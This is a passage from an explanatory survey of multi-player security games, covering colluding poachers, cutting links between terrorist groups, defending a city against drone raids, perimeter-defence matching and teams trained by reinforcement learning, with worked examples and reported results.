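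Ou, Tambe and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Imbalanced Collusive Security Games*, from experiments with 1,800 people that this time included attackers with unequal rewards. If attackers are assumed to be rational, the defender's best strategy is always to break up the collusion. Under their model of imperfectly rational attackers, this is the best strategy only when the rewards are unequal. When the rewards are equal, the defender does better under that model to limit the damage, because collusion is hard to prevent.

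Unequal rewards help the defender because she doesn't have to create the whole difference between the poachers' gains herself. Suppose both northern sites double in value, to 8 and 4. The even plan is still the best one if the poachers can't collude, and it now lets the north poacher gain 4 alone and the south poacher 2. Together they would gain 8, so the north poacher's half would be no more than he gets alone, and the ranger can keep them from colluding without moving any guard time.

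### Partners who can bargain

All of this relies on the equal split. Gholami defends it by citing inequity aversion and the identical rewards in her experiments. She also says she wanted to study why people join without also studying how they bargain. Her programs can handle other splits if they are fixed in advance.

Attackers who can agree on a split after seeing the coverage are much harder to separate. Under the plan that breaks up the poachers' partnership, they could collude and each keep what his own site brings in, including the bonus. The north poacher would get 4.00 instead of 3.20, and the south poacher 2.40 instead of 1.60. This split works against any coverage, because the bonus never makes an attack less valuable. Unless the ranger can make every attack fail, rational poachers who are free to bargain will collude. In the example, her best plan is the one that allows collusion,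 with a loss of 5.63.

A defender who can't undermine an agreement between attackers can still try to keep them from reaching each other. *Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) studies this defence for terrorist groups, which share money, weapons and training. Instead of guarding sites, the defender cuts the links between groups, for example by closing a front company, freezing bank accounts or posting sentries on a road. The defender incurs a cost for each link cut.

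### Coalitions on a network

In Guo and colleagues' model, each group has certain skills and can use each skill in a limited number of attacks. Each type of attack has a value and requires a particular set of skills. Groups can form a coalition only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them all. A coalition's value is the most its members can gain by combining their skills.

How a coalition divides its gains matters only because some members might leave. A division is stable if no subset of the groups could gain more by leaving than its members receive now. In cooperative game theory, the set of stable divisions is called the core. Sometimes no division is stable, so Guo and colleagues use the least core, which allows subsets a small gain from leaving and keeps that allowance as low as possible while some division still qualifies.

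Two coalitions that merge can always carry out both of their old plans, so merging never lowers their total value, and they can divide any surplus so that nobody is worse off. Each group of attackers that stays connected after the defender's cuts can therefore form one stable coalition. The defender chooses her cuts to minimise the total value of these coalitions plus the cost of cutting.

For example, suppose four groups are linked in a chain, A–B–C–D. A has explosives, C has vehicles and D has money. B has no useful skill but knows both A and C. Each skill can be used in only one attack. An attack with explosives and a vehicle is worth 6, and a larger one that also needs money is worth 10.

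| Link cut | Coalitions | Value of their attacks | Cost of the cut | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C and D together | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C–D | A, B and C; D alone | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B–C | A and B; C and D | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A–B | A alone; B, C and D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

B matters only because of its links, and the defender should cut the one between B and C. The cheapest cut prevents only the larger attack. But if both of the other links cost 9 to cut, she would do best to cut C–D and accept the smaller attack.

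### Choosing the cuts

Guo and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the defender's best set of cuts on every network. The proof uses the problem of separating three marked points in a network from one another by cutting links with the least total weight. Three groups each have a different special skill, and any attack that combines two of these skills is so valuable that the defender has to prevent it. She must therefore separate the three groups from one another, and the other groups are just go-betweens. It is also NP-hard for a coalition of attackers to work out its most valuable set of attacks.

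The exact method is an integer program with a variable for every possible coalition, which is far too many for a large network. Guo and colleagues use column generation, which builds up a short list of coalitions much as the algorithm for alarm units builds up its list of joint routes. A quick greedy search grows coalitions from each group in turn, looking for a missing one that would change the answer. If it finds none, a slower program looks for the best missing coalition. Because the solution may cut a fraction of a link, a further search tries each partly cut link as fully cut and as fully intact.

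To search for missing coalitions, the slower program needs each one's value. It estimates this quickly by allowing fractions of attacks, which can overstate the value. The fractional solution contains at most one fractional attack type per skill, and the coalition could carry out any one of these attacks at least once. The estimate is therefore at most 1 + *s* times the true value, where *s* is the number of skills, and the defender's loss is at most 1 + *s* times the smallest possible loss. For the 20 skills in the tests, this guarantees only that the loss is at most 21 times the smallest possible.

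On randomly generated networks, the method did much better than that. It came close to the optimum and clearly beat a genetic algorithm, a standard search method that improves solutions by mutating and recombining them. Guo and colleagues report that it can also handle networks as large as one from the Middle East, which has 76 terrorist groups with an average of 3.4 links each.

They also checked what happens if the defender misjudges how much the attackers value each type of attack. Even with errors of up to 30%, the plans from the slower version of the method remained almost optimal. This is more reassuring than the knife-edge result in the park, but the test still assumes that the defender knows every link and every group's skills, which clandestine groups try to hide. If A and C in the example have a contact she doesn't know about, cutting B–C separates nobody. She spends 4 on the cut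 and still suffers the attack worth 10, so she would have done better to do nothing.

The assumption that merging never hurts also ignores the risk that a new member will inform on the rest, which is one reason such groups often stay small. If this risk is large, some connected groups would stay apart without any cuts, and the defender would be using resources to prevent coalitions that would never have formed.

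Guo and colleagues' defender doesn't protect any sites, and Gholami's can't cut links, but the park example shows how much a defender who does both could gain from a cut. If the two poachers can bargain freely, the ranger can't hold her loss below 5.63. If she cuts the link between them, she can return to the even plan and lose 4, which is 1.63 less. If the poachers always split equally and act rationally, she can already hold her loss to 4.80 by shifting her guard time, so the cut saves her only 0.80.

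## Teams on both sides: drone raids on a city

Gholami's poachers needed a reason to work together, but here each team has one commander and one aim. The new difficulty is that attackers and defenders move across the same map at the same time. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models a raid in which several drones fly over a city and each can strike several places, while the defender's drones try to intercept them.

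### The city game

The map is a graph of sites. The defender's loss when a site is hit can differ from the attacker's gain, since the defender may care most about lives and the attacker about infrastructure. The defender has *D* drones. The attacker has *A* drones, each with enough payload for *P* strikes and enough battery for *B* time steps. In each time step, every drone flies to a neighbouring site or hovers, and both actions use one unit of battery. A strike takes no time, so a defending drone can stop it only if it is already at the site. A defending drone destroys any attacking drone it meets at a site.

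Each side's payoff is the sum over all the sites lost, and a site can be lost only once. Catching a drone earns the defender nothing directly, but it stops the drone from striking again.

The defender doesn't know where an attacking drone is until its first strike, and from then on she can track it. The attacker never sees her drones, and his own drones don't learn when others are lost. He therefore fixes a route for each drone before the raid, along with the moments at which it strikes, and he has to plan any diversion in advance too. The defender chooses starting positions and a rule that gives her next moves in every state of the game. A state consists of

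- the positions of her drones,
- the last known position of each attacking drone, which may be "unknown" or "destroyed", and
- the list of sites already lost.

The defender commits to a probability distribution over such rules. The attacker knows the distribution but not which rule was drawn, and picks the routes that serve him best. The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the attacker's payoff is within ε of what his best response would give him, and the defender's payoff is within ε of the most she could get.

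An attacker seems unlikely to learn such a large plan by watching, because many of the states would never occur in practice. Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the assumption. They argue that overestimating the attacker makes the defence somewhat less efficient, whereas underestimating him can lead to more damage than the plan allows for.

If the batteries last for only one step, nobody moves and the game becomes the one with several simultaneous attacks that Korzhyk and colleagues studied. Finding the defender's best strategy in that game is NP-hard, so it is also NP-hard in the drone game.

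### Three neighbourhoods and two drones

A small map from the paper shows why the defender should randomise. It has three neighbourhoods, too far apart for a drone to fly from one to another in time. Each has two sites worth 1 each, and nothing else has any value. Both sides have two drones, and each attacking drone can strike twice, so it can take both sites in an undefended neighbourhood.

A defending drone that stands on one of the two sites protects it for the whole game. How much the attacker can expect to take then depends on how the defender chooses where her drones stand:

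| Choice of neighbourhoods | Choice of site within each | Sites lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same two | Always the same | 3 |
| Random pair | Always the same | 2.67 |
| Random pair | Random | 2 |

In the first row, one attacking drone takes both sites in the undefended neighbourhood, and the other takes the unguarded site in a defended one. In the second row, each neighbourhood has a defender with probability 2/3. In the third row, an attacking drone that enters a defended neighbourhood also has a probability of 1/2 of meeting the defender at its first target.

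### Finding a plan for a whole city

A real city has far too many sites and routes for anyone to solve the game directly. Mutzari and colleagues' algorithm, S2D2 (Sequential Stackelberg Drone Defense), breaks the game into pieces like those in the example.

**Dividing the map.** The program ignores sites worth less to the attacker than a threshold δ. It puts two sites in the same neighbourhood if at least one is valuable and a drone can fly between them on one battery. It then drops neighbourhoods worth little to the attacker and looks for the smallest δ at which the layout meets the conditions in the next subsection. If no δ works, it groups the sites with a standard clustering method that gives more weight to the sites the defender values most.

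For each neighbourhood, the program then solves a game between one attacking drone and one defending drone. The defending drone is present only with probability λ, and the program solves the game for several values of λ because the attacker's behaviour depends on it. If a defender is unlikely to be there, the attacker takes the richest route.

This also lets the program discard many routes. An attacker who takes the richest route gets at least 1 − λ times its full value, even if a defender who is present always stops the attack completely. If that route is worth 12 and λ is 0.25, no route worth less than 9 can be the attacker's best choice. The program then solves one linear program for each remaining route, just as a defender can for each site that a lone attacker might strike. If too many routes remain, it uses a random sample of them.

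**Assigning the drones.** Each neighbourhood acts as a single site. The program chooses the probability that each neighbourhood gets a defending drone, and these probabilities sum to at most *D*. The attacker picks the *A* neighbourhoods that give him the highest payoff. The payoffs don't change in proportion to the probabilities, because the attacker switches routes as the risk rises. The program therefore approximates the payoff curves with straight segments, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program.

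In the resulting defence, one joint random draw decides which neighbourhoods get a drone, with at most one in each. Each drone then separately draws a starting point and a rule for reacting to a strike at random, and it stays in its neighbourhood throughout. If several attacking drones appear there, it picks one at random and ignores the others.

### When the plan is provably close to the best

Mutzari and colleagues prove that the plan is approximately optimal if the city's layout meets four conditions:

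1. No drone can reach a valuable site from outside its neighbourhood before the battery runs out.
2. There are more than four times as many neighbourhoods as drones on the larger team, and the neighbourhoods are of similar value to the attacker.
3. One drone can take nearly everything of value in an undefended neighbourhood, so sending a second adds little.
4. A single defending drone prevents nearly all the damage in its neighbourhood.

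Both sides then lose little by spreading out and staying put, so the large game can be split into small neighbourhood games. The error is at most 2δ*AP* plus twice the error in solving the neighbourhood games. With four attacking drones and four strikes each, the first term is 32δ.

The fourth condition is much stricter than it sounds. With four drones on each side there must be at least 17 neighbourhoods, and the exact form of the condition then requires a defending drone to cut the attacker's expected gain in a neighbourhood to less than 3/(64 × 17), or about 1/360, of what he would gain there undefended. But the attacker's drone can strike where it first appears, and the defending drone can start at only one site. If a neighbourhood has two equally valuable sites, the first strike alone brings the attacker at least a quarter of his undefended gain. With more than two equal sites and four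 strikes per drone, he still gets at least 3/16 of it.

The condition can therefore hold only if each neighbourhood has one site worth hundreds of times more than any other, and a defender could protect that site by staying there. Mutzari and colleagues note that their small example fails the condition and expect larger neighbourhoods to come closer to meeting it, but greater size doesn't remove the problem of the first strike. Evidence that S2D2 works in ordinary cities has to come from experiments.

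### Tests on 80 cities

The researchers took the street networks of 80 cities from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The networks had between about 2,200 and 277,000 nodes. The researchers drew site values at random from two very uneven distributions, and for six cities they also used values based on 1-to-5 ratings by seven security and defence experts. Each side had four drones, and each attacking drone had six units of battery and four strikes, except in tests that varied these numbers.

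They compared S2D2 with a simple greedy method. Each of its drones independently picks a neighbourhood, with a probability proportional to the value at stake there, and starts at a random point. It then heads for the valuable site nearest to the attacker that it can reach first. The ratio in the table is the defender's loss under the greedy method divided by her loss under S2D2:

| Test | Ratio of losses |
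|---|---|
| 80 cities, random values | 2.84 on average |
| 6 cities, expert values | 1.34 on average, below 1 in one city |
| 6 cities, expert values, attacker's values misjudged by 10% | 1.41 on average, above 1 in every city |
| One large city, 4 to 12 defending drones | 2 to 4 |
| One large city, 3 to 7 strikes per attacking drone | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| One large city, 4 to 8 units of battery | 1.7 to 4 |

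In the one city where the greedy method did better, S2D2 had computed each payoff curve from only three values of λ. With ten values, S2D2 did better in all six cities. Its advantage is still much smaller with expert values than with random ones, probably because the expert values vary less. They are on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas in one of the two random distributions about one site in twenty is worth more than 700 times as much as a typical site, so guarding the right sites matters much more.

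S2D2 took about 15 times as long as the greedy method on large maps, and the largest map took 3.5 hours on one processor. The running time grows exponentially with battery capacity, since longer flights allow many more routes. In the large city, it rose from about 17 minutes with a capacity of 7 units to 66 minutes with 8.

All these tests used the attacker that S2D2 computes, who keeps each drone in its own neighbourhood. The results therefore don't measure how much he could gain by ignoring those boundaries. They also don't compare S2D2 with the optimum, which nobody can compute for maps of this size. The attacker can't react to what he sees, either. Mutzari and colleagues expect that an attacker who could see the defending drones would do more damage, and they leave that game for later work.

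### Matching defenders to attackers

In perimeter-defence games, attackers approach a protected area and the defenders usually move along its boundary to meet them. In the basic versions, all the players can see each other, so the defenders must decide which defender meets which attacker rather than guess where an attack will come.

An exact solution is infeasible to compute even for small teams. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*, Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016) study players who move in a plane. Each player's position takes two numbers, so a game of one against one has four dimensions. They solved this game on a laptop in about 30 minutes, using a grid with 45 points in each dimension, or about 4 million points in total. A game of four against four has 16 dimensions, and a grid with 45 points in each would have more than 10²⁶ points.

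Chen and colleagues therefore solve only the game between one defender and one attacker and apply the result to every pair. They draw a link between a defender and an attacker if that defender is sure to win, then choose as many links as possible without using anyone twice. This is a maximum matching, which a computer finds quickly. If the matching has *m* links, at most *N* − *m* of the *N* attackers can get through. In their example with four on each side, solving the pairs exactly gives four links, so no attacker gets through. A faster approximation finds three links, which guarantees only that at most one attacker gets through.

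The defenders can recompute the matching as everyone moves, and the guarantee never gets worse as long as each defender plays well against her own attacker. In one simulation, the guarantee improved from three links to four when the attackers played suboptimally. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) applies matching to a three-against-three game in which the defenders receive information late.

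### What matching misses

A matching leaves out attackers whom two defenders can stop together but neither can stop alone. Suppose two defenders stand 10 units apart on a long straight boundary, an intruder is 6 units out from the midpoint between them, and all three move at the same speed. The left-hand defender cannot stop him alone, because he can veer right and travel about 6.3 units to a boundary point 7 units from her. The right-hand defender cannot stop him alone either, because he can veer left. Together they can stop him by closing in. Every boundary point between them is within 5 units of one defender, and he needs to travel at least 6 to reach any of them. As they close in, he ends up directly in front of one of them, and she can then match his movement along the boundary.

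There is no link between this intruder and either defender, so under a matching he counts as getting through. Shishika, Paulos and Kumar (2019), in *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games*, measured how many guaranteed captures matching misses. They placed 39 intruders around a boundary with 40 defenders, each of whom could catch one intruder, and tried 10,000 random starting positions for each distance. When the intruders start very close to the boundary, nearly all of them get through whatever the defenders do. When they start far away, matching is almost as good as any method. At an intermediate distance, where a better defence lets about 20 intruders through, the number of captures that matching guarantees can be up to 15 lower.

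An earlier method added pincer movements by treating each pair of defenders as an extra player, but choosing the best combination was NP-hard. Shishika and colleagues found a polynomial-time method. For the stretch of boundary between any two defenders, they count the intruders who can reach its midpoint before either defender, and the other defenders on that stretch. If there are three such intruders and only one other defender, at least two intruders get through. The intruders get their best guarantee by choosing separate stretches with the largest total surplus of intruders over defenders.

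The defenders first set aside the intruders they can't stop, then assign pincers, and then match the remaining defenders to single intruders. A defender can take part in two pincers at once if both need her to move in the same direction. In a simulation with six defenders and five intruders, this was the only way to stop all five, and matching defenders to single intruders would have guaranteed only four captures. If no stretch needs more than one pincer from the two defenders at its ends, both teams can guarantee the same result, so neither can do better.

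### Defenders who can't talk

Teams usually need radio contact to agree on which defender should intercept which intruder. In *CARE*, Vijay, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that needs none. Each defender considers only intruders closer than the nearest visible teammate. Two defenders may still chase the same intruder at first, but the area each considers shrinks as they converge, and one of them soon drops out. Between chases, defenders move their waiting positions towards the directions from which they have seen intruders come.

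Over 38,600 simulated episodes, this silent rule caught a slightly larger share of intruders than two methods that used communication. Its capture rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of a method that divides up the boundary, and 0.5 points higher than that of one in which defenders bid for intruders. Without messages, the bidding method's capture rate fell by 16.1 points. Letting neighbours share their current targets raised the silent rule's capture rate by only 0.04 points. However, the intruders in Vijay and colleagues' simulations follow fixed routes and never react or cooperate.

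### More defenders or faster ones

In *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, Otte and Groß (2026) ask for the longest boundary that *n* slow defenders can hold against one fast attacker. The boundary is a loop around a cylinder, so inner and outer laps have the same length. Each defender blocks a stretch of length *d* and moves at speed *v*. The attacker moves at a higher speed *w* and starts at the boundary in front of a defender.

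The attacker runs along the boundary to get past her. She runs the same way and can block him for a time *d*/(*w* − *v*). The next defender comes from the opposite direction and has to reach her before that time is up. They approach each other at speed 2*v*, so the gap between their stretches can be at most 2*vd*/(*w* − *v*). Adding up the stretches and gaps gives the longest boundary they can hold:

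*C* = *nd* + (*n* − 1) × 2*vd*/(*w* − *v*).

Speed appears only in the second part, so it is no help to a lone defender. For a team, its worth depends on how fast the attacker is. The table starts from four defenders with *d* = 1 and *v* = 1 and doubles one quantity at a time:

| Team | Longest boundary, attacker's speed 3 | Longest boundary, attacker's speed 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four defenders | 7 | 4.67 |
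| Eight defenders | 15 | 9.56 |
| Four defenders, twice the range | 14 | 9.33 |
| Four defenders, twice the speed | 16 | 5.50 |

Doubling the defenders' speed is best when the attacker is up to about 3.1 times as fast as the original defenders. Against a faster attacker, doubling the number of defenders is better. The formula assumes that the defenders start in the best positions and always see the attacker. It covers only one attacker, so it doesn't show how much a second attacker would gain by running the other way.

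### Teams that learn

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when both sides are teams whose members randomise separately. Many researchers instead train simulated teams against each other, but a team often learns to beat only the opponents it has met. In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025), pursuers did well against the evader they had trained on and worse against another. Adding a program that estimates which evader they face helped pursuers that started with the wrong strategy but worsened the performance of those that started with the right one.

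*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses the double-oracle method, in which each side keeps adding a best response to the other's current mix of strategies. The attackers could choose between an evasive route and the shortest one, and at first they captured the flag. The defence's first learned response stopped the evasive route but not the shortest. By the end, the defence had two responses that each stopped both routes, and the attackers' captures fell from one to none, though that guarantee covers only these two routes.

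Another remedy is to keep old opponents in training. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pursuing drones and their target both learn. Each side plays half of its training games against the other's latest strategy and half against a pool of earlier ones, chosen mostly for how hard they are to beat.

In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025), Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras trained two teams of 100 against each other. Blue players try to reach target cells on a grid, and Red players try to stop them. A player in a cell where the other team outnumbers its own risks being put out of action, and the risk grows with the difference in numbers. All members of a team share one strategy, which depends on a player's own position and on how both teams are spread over the grid.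 The loss from using the best shared strategy instead of separate ones for each member shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the smaller team's size.

Jeloka and colleagues first checked their method on a version of rock-paper-scissors with a known value of −1/3, and it scored −0.331. They then played it against four other learning methods on a four-by-four grid, where the score measures how much of the Blue team reaches the targets and how long it stays there. Their Blue team scored between 82.6 and 86.3 against the other methods' Red teams, while the other methods' Blue teams scored at most 62.0 against their Red team. Their own Blue team scored 76.3 against their own Red team. On a larger grid, Blue learned to feint towards one target before turning to another.

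A strategy that beats other learned teams may still be vulnerable to an opposing team that studies it. The square-root bound holds against such a team, even if its members use separate strategies. But the bound applies to the best shared strategy, which training may not find, and it doesn't give a figure for teams of 100.
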